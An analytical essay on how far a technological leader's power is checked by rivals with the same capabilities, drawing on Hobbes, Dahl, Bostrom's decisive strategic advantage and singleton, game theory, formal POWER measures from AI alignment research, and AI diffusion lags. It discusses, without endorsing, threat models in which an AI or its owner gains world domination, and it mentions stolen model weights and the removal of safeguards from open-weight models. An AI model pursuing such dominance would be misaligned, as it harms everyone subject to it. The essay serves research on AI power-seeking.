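# How far concentrated technological power is limited by competitors with the same capabilities

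## Power to shape the world and power over other people

Technological power is the ability that tools, machines and applied knowledge give to whoever holds them. Political theorists, strategists and, more recently, researchers studying advanced artificial intelligence have asked what happens when one actor (a state, a company, a small group, perhaps a machine) holds far more of it than anyone else. A common intuition is that at some level of technology the holder gets its way. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the literary scholar and novelist C. S. Lewis traced this intuition to the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. He argued that magic and applied science grew out of the same impulse in that period, "to subdue reality to the wishes of men". Marlowe's Faustus expects everything that moves between the poles to obey him. Francis Bacon rejected magic because it did not work, but he shared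 the magician's goal.

How much control a technology gives its holder depends on the resistance the holder has to overcome. Damming a river is a hard problem, but it would be harder if an opposing engineer were studying the dam and looking for a way round it. When other people have a stake in the outcome and some means of affecting it, a technology's performance in isolation is a poor guide to what its holder can achieve, and it is a worse guide if those people have the same technology.

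Some of the disagreement comes from the word "power", which covers two different abilities. Power-to is the ability to bring about an outcome, such as crossing an ocean, curing an infection or flattening a city. Power-over is the ability to make another agent do what it would not otherwise do. Thomas Hobbes was describing power-to in chapter 10 of *Leviathan* (1651) when he defined a man's power as his "present means to obtain some future apparent good". *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964), William Riker's review of rival definitions, includes one that treats power as the ability to restrict outcomes. Under that definition, an actor who cannot narrow the range of what may happen has no control over the future.

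A person can have power to shape the world without power over other people, and the reverse. A hermit with a good well can get water but has power over no one, while a blackmailer may be able to do very little except frighten one rich man. Yet many outcomes consist partly of what other people do or don't do, and the power to bring about those outcomes depends on them. If two people share an office and either can set the thermostat, each has complete power over the temperature while the other is out. When both are in and disagree, neither can settle the temperature, even though both can still work the thermostat as well as before.

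### Power as what resistance leaves over

In *The Elements of Law* (1640), eleven years before *Leviathan*, Hobbes includes resistance in his definition of power. He starts from the faculties of body and mind and adds the riches, authority, friendship and good fortune that people acquire through them. But because one man's power resists and hinders the effects of another's, he concludes that power is only "the excess of the power of one above that of another". Equal powers, he adds, destroy one another when opposed.

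To use invented numbers, a ruler of strength 10 who meets opposition of strength 9 has a power of 1. Three centuries after Hobbes, the psychologist John French similarly defined the power of A over B as the greatest force A can bring to bear on B, minus the greatest resistance B can mobilise against it. The subtraction applies only when the two powers are, in Hobbes's word, "opposed". The wealth of two neighbours who want different things does not cancel out, so equality alone does not reduce the power of either. The subtraction also doesn't show whether a lead of one unit brings a slight advantage or the whole prize, a question that the theory of contests addresses.

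Sandra Field (2014) argues that Hobbes's concept of political power changed between his early and late works, so the definition in the *Elements* may not apply to *Leviathan*. But resistance appears again in *Leviathan*. Hobbes writes in chapter 13 that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by plotting in secret or by joining forces with others who face the same danger. The weak man does not have to become strong to do this, since he can attack while the strong man sleeps or find enough frightened neighbours to help him. On this account, the weak can undermine a stronger man's supremacy, but killing him is not enough to let them rule in his place.

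The strong are never at ease. Hobbes thinks the most reasonable way for them to become safe is "anticipation", which means mastering as many people as they can, by force or trickery, until no other power is great enough to endanger them. He compares kings to gladiators who always have their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. In chapter 17 he says that no particular number of people is enough to make a group secure, because its security depends on how it compares with the enemy it fears. When both sides are small, a small addition to either is enough for it to win.

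It is doubtful how far this carries over to technology. When Hobbes turns from strength of body to the equality of minds, he himself sets aside science, the skill of proceeding by general rules, because very few people have it and then only in a few things. But science produces the advantages at issue here. A leader (the actor ahead in a technology) whose weapons operate around the clock and whose surveillance uncovers conspiracies early is not much like the strong man of chapter 13. Hobbes's claim of equality is an empirical one about people with roughly similar means, and a large enough technical lead could make it false.

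### Dahl's measure

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl gave what is still the most widely accepted definition of power-over. On his definition, one actor has power over another in so far as the first can make the second act differently from how it would have acted anyway. A policeman who turns traffic off its usual course has power over the drivers, but a man who stands on a street corner and commands them to keep to the right does not, because they would have done so anyway.

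Dahl expressed the idea as a difference between two probabilities. Let p1 be the probability that B does x if A takes some action, and p2 the probability that B does x if A does not take it. The amount of A's power, M (from the German *Macht*), is then

M = p1 − p2

Dahl measures one actor's power over another by how much the first actor's action changes the probability that the second does something. In one of his examples, a student, Jones, has a 0.01 probability of reading a certain book over the holidays, which rises to 0.99 if his teacher threatens to fail him for not reading it. The teacher's power over Jones is the difference, 0.98. In another example, the Senate raises taxes with probability 0.4 if the President appeals for it on television and 0.1 if he does not, so the President's power is 0.3. If the action doesn't change the probability, there is no power. The measure can also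 be negative, as when a father's request that his son stay home to mow the lawn reliably makes the son go swimming instead.

A variation on the case of Jones, with made-up figures, shows the effect of a competitor. Suppose another teacher can give Jones the same credit without the reading. Jones's own teacher still has the right to fail him and can still threaten to do so, but the probability that Jones reads the book is now, say, 0.21, and M drops from 0.98 to 0.20. The teacher's resources have not changed. Dahl calls such resources the base of power, which is "inert, passive" until someone exploits it.

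Dahl also warned against adding up power into a single total. For example, he could get each of ten students to come to an examination on Friday, and the New Haven police could stop about half of the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought no one could say which of them had more power unless they were willing to treat the two relationships as comparable.

### Why resources are not yet control

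In *Power and International Relations*, David Baldwin, a scholar of international relations, treats power as a relationship between actors. He objects to an older tradition in his field that measured a state's power by adding up its population, territory, wealth, armies and navies, because it confuses the resources a state has with the relationship itself. Power has a scope, which is the part of another actor's behaviour it can affect, and a domain, which is the set of actors it can affect. Japan, for example, may have more influence on economic questions than on military ones, while the reverse may be true of North Korea. Russia's domain is smaller than the Soviet Union's was. Power also has a weight, which is the probability that an attempt to use it succeeds, and costs, both for the actor who exerts it and for the one who complies.

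The same resource can therefore help its owner a great deal in one situation and do harm in another. Aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs are a liability when conventional bombs are needed and there is no time to reload. A stockpile of arms that deters one country may set off an arms race with another. Baldwin compares talking about a state's capabilities in general to judging a hand of cards without knowing whether the game is poker or bridge. Calling something a power resource also assumes something about the people it is used on, since threats, he notes, do not work very well against masochists. Hobbes made part of this point in his discussion of a man's worth, where he wrote that an able commander is highly valued in war but not in peace.

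Some scholars reply that so much specification makes prediction nearly impossible. Baldwin answers that analysts may define scope and domain as broadly as their purpose requires, which seems right. What he calls fungibility, the ease with which a resource useful in one matter can serve in others, poses a harder challenge. Money is the standard example. If some technology were useful for almost everything, from designing weapons to winning arguments, listing scopes would start to look pedantic. Baldwin accepts that money, time and information are more fungible than most resources, but not that a resource grows more fungible because someone has more of it. A rich man can buy more things than a poor man, but his dollar is no more versatile. Versatility also does not remove opposition, since a bidder still loses an auction to a richer bidder however fungible money is.

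### Lewis on power over nature

Lewis doubted that technology ever gives people power-to without giving some of them power-over. He argued that what we call man's power over nature is "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". His examples are the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. Those who make, sell or license such things can withhold them from everyone else, and flying as a passenger doesn't make someone powerful, just as paying to be carried doesn't make him strong. People are also the targets of bombs dropped from aeroplanes and propaganda broadcast by wireless. With contraception, especially when it is used for selective breeding, the living decide who will exist and what they will be like, and the unborn have no say.

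Lewis's concern would remain even if better morals put an end to misuse. He allows that public ownership and public control of research could change the situation. Without a world state, however, they would still leave one nation with power over others, and within a world state they would leave a government with power over its people. Once breeding and education can produce whatever kind of person the planners choose, he expects a few hundred people to rule over billions.

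Lewis's point about withholding is the weakest of these, because it depends on there being few sellers. If ten airlines fly a route, none of them can stop a passenger from flying by refusing to sell a ticket, unless they all agree to refuse. A country that acquires its own air force may deter its neighbour from bombing it, but the neighbour's bombs are still dangerous. Later generations have even less protection, since no rival can bargain on their behalf. The only resistance Lewis grants them is to rebel against the traditions and surroundings they inherit.

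### World domination, the singleton and unipolarity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the intuition about all-conquering technology more precise. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), a reader's guide to the relevant chapter, defines this as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

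A decisive strategic advantage belongs to an actor, who may choose not to use it, whereas a singleton is a condition of the whole world and can arise without conquest. Bostrom's examples of singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a self-enforcing moral code that spreads until everyone follows it. He considers a technological breakthrough one plausible route to a singleton, because an agency with a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology could use that lead to stop others from catching up.

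Unipolarity is a much weaker condition than a singleton or a decisive strategic advantage. In the study of international relations, the term means a system with one great power, as many scholars described the world after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The other states keep their own governments, armies and policies. Even if they cannot match the great power, they may refuse its demands, make its wars expensive, or wait for it to tire. A unipolar world is therefore not a singleton, because many independent agencies remain at the highest level. Being the strongest state also does not amount to a decisive strategic advantage, because a state can outclass every other and still be unable to dominate them all.

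Bostrom's notion of advantage is also relative to the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. The ability to wreck every city on earth does not by itself let an actor govern any of them. In Hobbes's terms, a decisive strategic advantage is an excess of power over whatever the rest of the world can put up against it, so nobody can judge it from the technology alone. Grace similarly observes that copies of one AI system might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and yet give no one such an advantage, because different parties control them. *Superintelligence 8* excerpts a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted an earlier step in the argument,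 the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale tries to make the term testable by replacing domination with the ability, and the plausible political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. This is easier to check, but it is a different concept. Bostrom distinguished having an advantage from being willing to use it, and a leader that can halt its rivals' research may still be far from controlling their taxes or borders.

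Whether anyone could reach such a position depends on three questions. The first is whether rivals get the technology. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply that Grace prints beside her summary, holds that they usually do, since new technologies tend to spread through the whole world or, in wartime, at least through a country or coalition. If the followers remain behind, the second question is whether the gap matters, or whether even a large lead brings only a modest gain. If the gap does matter, the third is whether the followers can resist without matching the leader's capabilities, by threatening harm that the leader is unwilling to bear, by sabotage, or by forming the kind of alliance that balance-of-power theorists expect of weaker states.

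## What an equally capable opponent takes away

Suppose a rival has caught up and can do everything the leader can. Philosophers of religion have long argued about the most extreme case, in which two agents are both omnipotent. Neither lacks strength or means, so if one fails to get its way, only the other can have stopped it.

### Two omnipotent agents

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* describes one omnipotent agent trying to move a feather while another tries to keep it still. Intuitively, neither has any effect on it. But then one lacks the power to move a feather and the other lacks the power to keep one still, which is absurd if both are omnipotent. The medieval theologian al-Ghazali argued that if one god decides on a course of action, the other must either help, which makes it a subordinate, or be able to resist, which makes the first god weak.

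The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Monotheism* gives a more careful version of al-Ghazali's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The wills of any two distinct persons can conflict.
2. If an omnipotent person's will conflicts with someone else's, the omnipotent person prevails.
3. Nobody whose will another person defeats is omnipotent.
4. If the wills of two omnipotent persons conflicted, each would defeat the other and neither would be omnipotent. That is a contradiction, so their wills cannot conflict.
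5. Two persons who were omnipotent by nature would have wills that can conflict (by 1) and cannot conflict (by 4). So there cannot be two such persons.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from the meaning of omnipotence. Step 5 needs the words "by nature" because a being that happened to be omnipotent might lose its omnipotence when a conflict broke out.

The obvious objection to step 1 is that two omnipotent beings could perhaps coexist if their wills never conflicted. The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that the three persons of the Christian Trinity are all omnipotent, and that each is necessarily all-knowing and morally perfect, so they would agree about every fact and every duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that facts and duties don't settle every choice. Whether a feather moves at noon may be morally optional, and two possible worlds may be equally good, as when John would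 enjoy a mushroom pizza exactly as much as a garlic one. Similar beings can still oppose each other, as when identical twins arm-wrestle to a stalemate.

Thomas Morris suggested a weaker condition under which two beings' wills might differ without ever conflicting. Whenever one being wanted something, the other could be indifferent to it but could not want the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that each being could then limit the other's power. Once one has willed that the feather move, the other can no longer will that it stay, and a being that can lose power over a feather so easily is not omnipotent.

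Around 1300, Duns Scotus argued in *Ordinatio* that two omnipotent beings could make each other impotent. If both existed necessarily, neither could destroy the other. But if nothing can exist against an omnipotent being's will, each could veto whatever the other wanted to create. Scotus considered whether they might make a pact, but argued that one of them would then have nothing to do, because the other's will would be enough to produce everything they agreed on.

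Mele and Smith (1988), in *The New Paradox of the Stone*, accept that two omnipotent beings may conflict, but deny that either would lose its omnipotence as a result. In their example, Fred tries to lift a stone while Barney tries to hold it in place. Following Thomas Aquinas, Mele and Smith say that even an omnipotent being cannot do what is logically impossible. It is logically impossible to move a stone that an omnipotent being wills to keep still, or to keep still a stone that an omnipotent being wills to move. Fred and Barney therefore both fail, but both remain omnipotent. The stone may move or stay where it is, but nothing causes it to do either.

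Mele and Smith acknowledge that, on this solution, Fred and Barney would accomplish less than an ordinary human being if they were in constant conflict and each always wanted to do more than frustrate the other. Mele and Smith still would not call them impotent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would not call them omnipotent, because it defines power as ability plus opportunity, and each has taken away the other's opportunity. The dispute is about a word, since on either account neither Fred nor Barney gets what he wants.

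### The value of a game

Rivals with finite power rarely cancel each other out so exactly. To measure how much an opponent takes away, we have to compare the best result an agent can get alone with the best it can guarantee when someone is trying to stop it.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) represents the situation of an agent acting alone as a tree, in which some branches are the agent's choices and others are chance events with fixed probabilities. The agent only has to work out the expected result of each plan and choose the best. An opponent's actions depend on what it expects the agent to do, so the agent cannot treat them as chance events with fixed probabilities.

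Two players, a matcher and a blocker, each secretly choose one of ten positions on a dial. The matcher wins if the positions are the same, and the blocker wins if they differ. If there is no blocker and the other position stays fixed, the matcher looks at it, copies it and wins every time.

A matcher or blocker that chooses last, knowing the other's choice, always wins. Mele and Smith similarly observe that when Fred and Barney take turns, the last to move wins, and the result doesn't show who is stronger. Choosing at random removes the advantage of choosing last. If either side picks each position with probability 1/10, the matcher wins one time in ten whatever the other side does. The matcher can therefore guarantee itself a one-in-ten chance of winning, and the blocker can stop it from doing better.

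In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that the two guarantees always meet in this way when two players have finitely many options, may choose at random, and are playing a constant-sum game, which is one where whatever one side gains the other loses. For the dial, his minimax theorem reads

max_p min_q W(p, q) = min_q max_p W(p, q)

Here W is the matcher's chance of winning, p is the set of probabilities with which the matcher chooses its positions, and q is the corresponding set for the blocker. The left-hand side is the highest chance of winning the matcher can guarantee even if the blocker knows p. The right-hand side is the lowest chance to which the blocker can limit the matcher even if the matcher knows q. The two sides are equal, and the amount is called the value of the game. For the dial it is 0.1, so an equally capable opponent takes away nine-tenths of the chance the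 matcher would have alone.

The players have to be equally good at hiding their own choices and predicting each other's, as well as able to reach the same positions. If the blocker chooses position 4 three times in ten, a matcher who knows this can win three times in ten by always choosing 4. A matcher who could predict every choice would again win every time, even though the blocker still had all ten positions.

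The theorem covers only two players. For larger games, theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies such that no player can do better by changing only its own. The computer scientist Constantinos Daskalakis and a colleague extended von Neumann's theorem to many-player zero-sum games (constant-sum games whose total is zero) that consist of separate two-player contests. Without that restriction, finding an equilibrium for even three players belongs to a class of problems for which computer scientists expect no efficient general method.

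### Blocking and achieving

The matcher and the blocker choose freely from the same ten positions, but the matcher wins only a tenth of the time. This is entirely because their goals differ: ten of the hundred possible pairs of choices meet the matcher's goal, and the other ninety meet the blocker's. If they swapped goals, they would also swap their chances of winning. On a dial with a hundred positions, the matcher would win only one time in a hundred.

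Blocking a plan is often easier than carrying it out, because ambitious plans usually need many things to go right and an opponent may have to spoil only one of them. If a plan has five necessary stages and an opponent has an independent 50% chance of stopping each one, the plan will succeed on average once in 32 attempts.

But the blocker has the harder job when the opponent wants to destroy something, because there are more ways to destroy a thing than to preserve it. A guard protecting the dial must stop every attempt to break it, since a vandal has to succeed only once.

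Being able to block an opponent also doesn't guarantee getting one's own way. Barney can prevent Fred from moving the stone, but on Mele and Smith's solution he cannot ensure that it stays still, since it may move without a cause. To ensure that it stays still, they write, he would have to defeat Fred as well as stalemate him. Finite agents can face the same limit for ordinary reasons, as when two states each stop the other's pipeline and neither gets its own built.

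### Measuring power among several agents

In 2021 Alex Turner, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems want what people want them to want), and his colleagues published a formal measure of one agent's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. They called it POWER, in capitals. Jacob Stavrianos, who tried to extend it to several agents under Turner's mentorship, gives a simplified definition:

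POWER = E[max_a r(a)]

Here r is a goal, expressed as a reward for each action a, and E is the average over the goals the agent might have. The quantity averaged is how well the agent could do at each goal.

When other agents are present, how well one of them could do depends on the rest. Stavrianos gives the example of a team project. A member has the most power over the result if her teammates do exactly as she asks, and the least if they all sabotage her. To cover the cases in between, he holds everyone else's strategy fixed and asks how well she could do against it:

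POWER(i, σ) = E[max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, σ_{−i})]

Here t_i is player i's goal, a_i is an action open to it, σ_{−i} stands for the other players' strategies, and f_i is the reward player i can then expect.

Stavrianos proves that in any constant-sum game where the players' rewards always add up to c, their POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c if and only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. This is because each player's best reply is worth at least as much to it as its current strategy. Added over all the players, the best replies are therefore worth at least as much as the actual rewards, which total c. The two totals are equal only if every player is already making a best reply.

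For the dial, a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, so c is 1. When both players choose at random, the matcher has POWER 0.1 and the blocker 0.9, for a total of 1. If both always choose position 3, the matcher wins every time and has POWER 1. The blocker also has POWER 1, because it could win every time by moving to any other position. The total is 2, even though only one of them can win, because the blocker is making a mistake it could correct. The measure counts the same win twice, once for the matcher, who has it, and once for the blocker, who could take it.

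Stavrianos suggests that power therefore becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and stop leaving one another such openings. This goes further than the theorem, which does not establish that the total falls each time someone plays better. If the blocker switches from always choosing 3 to always choosing 4, it now wins, but the matcher could switch to 4 as well, so the total is still 2. The theorem also does not determine each player's share of the total, and two equally able players may have very unequal shares, as the dial shows. It applies to players who have wholly opposed interests and each choose once, at the same time. Extending it to a sequence of moves was planned for later work.

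*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) both propose measures of human power for AI systems designed to preserve it. In both, a person who can choose with certainty among k different goals has power log₂ k. Someone who can set a dial to any of ten positions has a power of about 3.3, and someone who can reach only one position has a power of 0. The later paper adds a reliability axiom, under which power rises if chances of success shift from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Suppose an opponent leaves each of the ten positions attainable with a probability of only 1/10. Shifting all of those chances to one position would make it certain, so by the axiom the scattered chances must be worth less than one certain position, which has a power of 0. The opponent has therefore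 reduced the person's power from about 3.3 to below zero.

An estimate of a person's power depends on how others are expected to act. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* distinguishes a cautious estimate of what a person can achieve, which assumes that the AI system takes the action worst for her, from an estimate based on how the system and other people are likely to behave. It uses the second to calculate power. This seems right for describing someone's present situation, but it gives a high score to a person who is safe only because nobody has yet turned against her.

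Tarsney argues that no notion of power useful for most goals can rank every set of options without knowing something about what the agent wants. He thinks power-seeking is easier to predict in agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and an agent facing an equal opponent does not have that chance.

### Shared interests, and luck

If the rules of the dial change so that both players win when they match, they can agree on a position and win every time, as the matcher did alone. An equally capable player who wants the same outcome therefore doesn't reduce the matcher's chance of winning, provided the two can coordinate. If they cannot communicate and both choose at random, they match one time in ten, the same rate as when they were opponents.

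Stavrianos suspects, but does not prove, that when all players have identical rewards, their total POWER is as large as if each had everyone else working for it. The friendly version of the dial shows that this needs a further condition. When both players choose at random, neither can raise its chance of success above one in ten by changing only its own choice, so each has a POWER of 0.1, although it could have 1.

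Two agents can be enemies because they want the same thing, as when two rulers each want to rule the world. Most rivals, though, have some interests in common and others that conflict, so equals usually have something to bargain over.

An agent whose equals agree with it may always get what it wants and still have little control. In *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980), the political theorist Brian Barry divided success into two parts:

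success = luck + decisiveness

Success is the probability of getting the outcome one wants. Luck is the probability that one would have got it without trying, and decisiveness is the difference that trying makes. Suppose a small country wants open sea lanes, and a large navy keeps them open for its own reasons. The country gets what it wants every year entirely by luck. For Barry, power depends on what someone could bring about under many different combinations of other people's wishes, including hostile ones. If the navy's owner decided to close the lanes, the small country could not keep them open.

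In the pact that Duns Scotus considered, the god with nothing to do is lucky in the same way, because everything it wants would have come about without it. The matcher's one win in ten is also luck if the blocker goes on choosing at random, because the matcher would win just as often if it never changed its setting. If the blocker would notice that the setting never changed and choose a different position, the matcher would never win without trying, so its one win in ten comes from its own efforts. Telling luck from decisiveness therefore requires knowing how the other side would have responded.

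This makes it hard to judge the power of a leader that has never met serious opposition. It may have succeeded because it could overcome anyone who resisted, or because nobody minded what it did. The difference appears only when someone with the means to resist wants a different outcome.

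## How fast rivals acquire the same technology

A rival can use a technology to resist the leader only after acquiring it. Diffusion is economists' term for the spread of a technology beyond its first holder. The lag is the time a follower (a rival behind the leader) needs to match what the leader can do now. Lags have ranged from weeks to generations, partly because followers acquire technology in different ways, some of which give them much less than the leader has.

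### What the follower receives

A follower that makes a discovery independently pays for all its own research, but it ends up with people who understand what they have built. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way for two people to exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ prevented copying by keeping the method secret, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found essentially the same method in 1977 and published it.

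Independent discovery is harder where research is expensive. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, considers whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete by inventing better methods. These smaller companies have good researchers, and their shortage of computing power pushes them to try risky ideas that might save it. But testing a new method also takes computing power, and Google and OpenAI, which had plenty, produced many of the most notable inventions, including reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering).

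Once a leader has shown that something can be done, a follower knows that the effort is worthwhile and often roughly where to look. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 is a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its debut, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. Several companies also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. Imitators avoid some dead ends, but they still have to run experiments and then train their own model. Epoch AI supposes that the training alone might take three months, during which the leader continues to improve.

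A follower that can use the leader's product can also copy its behaviour. Many AI developers train models on answers generated by a stronger model, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its model Claude. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a company match a broad range of abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Small copies are much less capable. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. The leader can also prevent this copying by keeping its best models to itself or selling them only to selected customers.

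Stolen software works as well for the thief as for the owner. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) gives the example of criminal groups that stole and used cyberweapons developed by the US government. The weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are also data in a file. A rival that steals them has the model but lacks the staff, data and methods needed to produce its successor, so it starts to fall behind again as soon as the leader improves. A stolen design for a physical weapon is less useful on its own because the thief still has to build the weapon, which is one reason why the Soviet Union, despite its spies, did not test an atomic bomb until 1949.

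Buying a technology is quicker than developing it, but the buyer depends on the seller. In August 1914 Britain seized two battleships that British shipyards had built for the Ottoman Empire, which had already paid for them. Chinese AI companies have a similar problem with chips. They rented advanced chips from data centres elsewhere in Asia, and then the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that one of them, Zhipu AI, postponed releases as a result.

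Some knowledge moves only with the people who have it. *High stakes for nations in the great AI race* says that AI companies recruit one another's key staff for the "secret sauce" they might know, but that knowledge spreads this way slowly and at high cost. A recruit brings a sense of what works and what doesn't, but not the old employer's computers, data or colleagues. Recruitment can also help the leader, since the richer company can usually offer more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

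Finally, a developer may give the technology away by publishing a model's weights, which lets anyone download, run and modify the model. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recount in *Beyond DeepSeek* how open-weight models became central to Chinese developers' efforts to respond to ChatGPT in late 2022, just after the United States had restricted their access to chips. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can remove the safeguards and share copies that the developer cannot recall. But users cannot necessarily train the next model, and they depend on somebody continuing to publish. Meta's chief executive championed open models in 2024, but within two years the company seemed to be retreating from them. Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek's success.

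### Lags in earlier technologies

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tabulated when various states acquired six strategically important technologies. These were the first two states in each race:

| Technology | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 |
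| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 |

The runner-up was never more than about five years behind, and in human spaceflight it was less than a month behind. Some of the dates depend on what counts as having the technology. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in 1957, before the United States did, so it comes second only if the dates are those of deployment. Its 1953 bomb lacked the two-stage design of the American one, and it did not test a two-stage bomb until 1955. These races were between two superpowers determined to win. Other countries took much longer, and China did not send a person into orbit until 2003.

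Most technologies spread slowly to most countries. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention. The estimate varies a little with the data and the model. Their 2008 draft gave 47 years, and *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, gives 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries. These averages include many countries that were not competing to acquire the technology, so they are a poor guide to how soon a leader's closest rival will catch up, though a better one to how long most of the world may have to go without it.

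New technologies spread between countries faster than they used to. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of adoption converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. But a technology can arrive in a country without many people using it. Comin and Mestieri (2013) found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* that over the past two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries in how long they took to adopt new technologies had narrowed, while the gap in how much they used them had widened.

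### Why access is not enough

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that whether a state adopts a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. If an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits, rich and established powers will adopt it and stay ahead. Newcomers may do better when it is cheap but requires a different kind of organisation, because they have fewer habits to break. Suicide bombing, for example, costs little, but young militant groups took it up more readily than old ones built around other methods.

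Aircraft carriers require both money and reorganisation. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918. But for most of the next two decades the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft, and admirals saw them mainly as scouts and support for battleships. The American and Japanese navies moved ahead of Britain in carrier warfare by learning to use carriers as an independent striking force, as Japan showed at Pearl Harbor in 1941. Most navies never acquired carriers. The Soviet Union put much of its effort into submarines and missiles that could sink American carriers, which suggests that a rival unable to copy a technology may still find a way to counter it.

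Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become harder to copy. A modern weapon has so many interacting parts that much of the knowledge needed to build it exists only in the experience of the engineers and firms that have done it before. A rival can't get that experience from blueprints or a captured example. Before the First World War, Germany put a comparable battleship into service only about three years after Britain's revolutionary HMS *Dreadnought*. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service twelve years after the American F-22, despite extensive cyber espionage, and Chinese industry had particular trouble making its engines.

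This argument applies unevenly to AI. A model's weights are very complex, but a person can use a computer to copy them perfectly without understanding them. But training a better model and making the chips both take the kind of experience that Gilli and Gilli describe. According to manufacturers' figures compared by Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs up to 50 quadrillion when running models.

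Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries overtake their rivals by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, through their whole economies, and that the attention paid to inventors is misplaced. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead economically. Ding attributes the American lead to the many ordinary engineers who could put machine tools to work in one industry after another. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* similarly argues that Thomas Edison became rich, but his being first with electricity did not especially benefit his country, and every developed country now has it. The comparison assumes that AI is no more important than electricity was.

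CSET (2021), a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise warned that states which use AI only to slightly improve what they already have will miss larger opportunities. If Ding is right, a country that is behind in invention may gain more from a technology than the country that invented it. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the five most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight. Epoch AI cautions that such rankings are somewhat misleading, since most people who use Claude, for example, probably don't go through OpenRouter.

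Ding's theory concerns economic growth over decades. An actor who wants to break into a power company's computers next month does not need a country full of engineers, and for that actor it matters a great deal who has the best model today.

### Measuring the lag in AI

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones, whose weights the developers keep private. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the open model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. It then found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that open model. Epoch counted the days between the two dates as the lag and averaged the lags over the whole period.

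The "not significantly better" standard makes it easier for an open model to count as having caught up. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and the open model had to come out ahead in only 5% of the samples. If its main score had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months.

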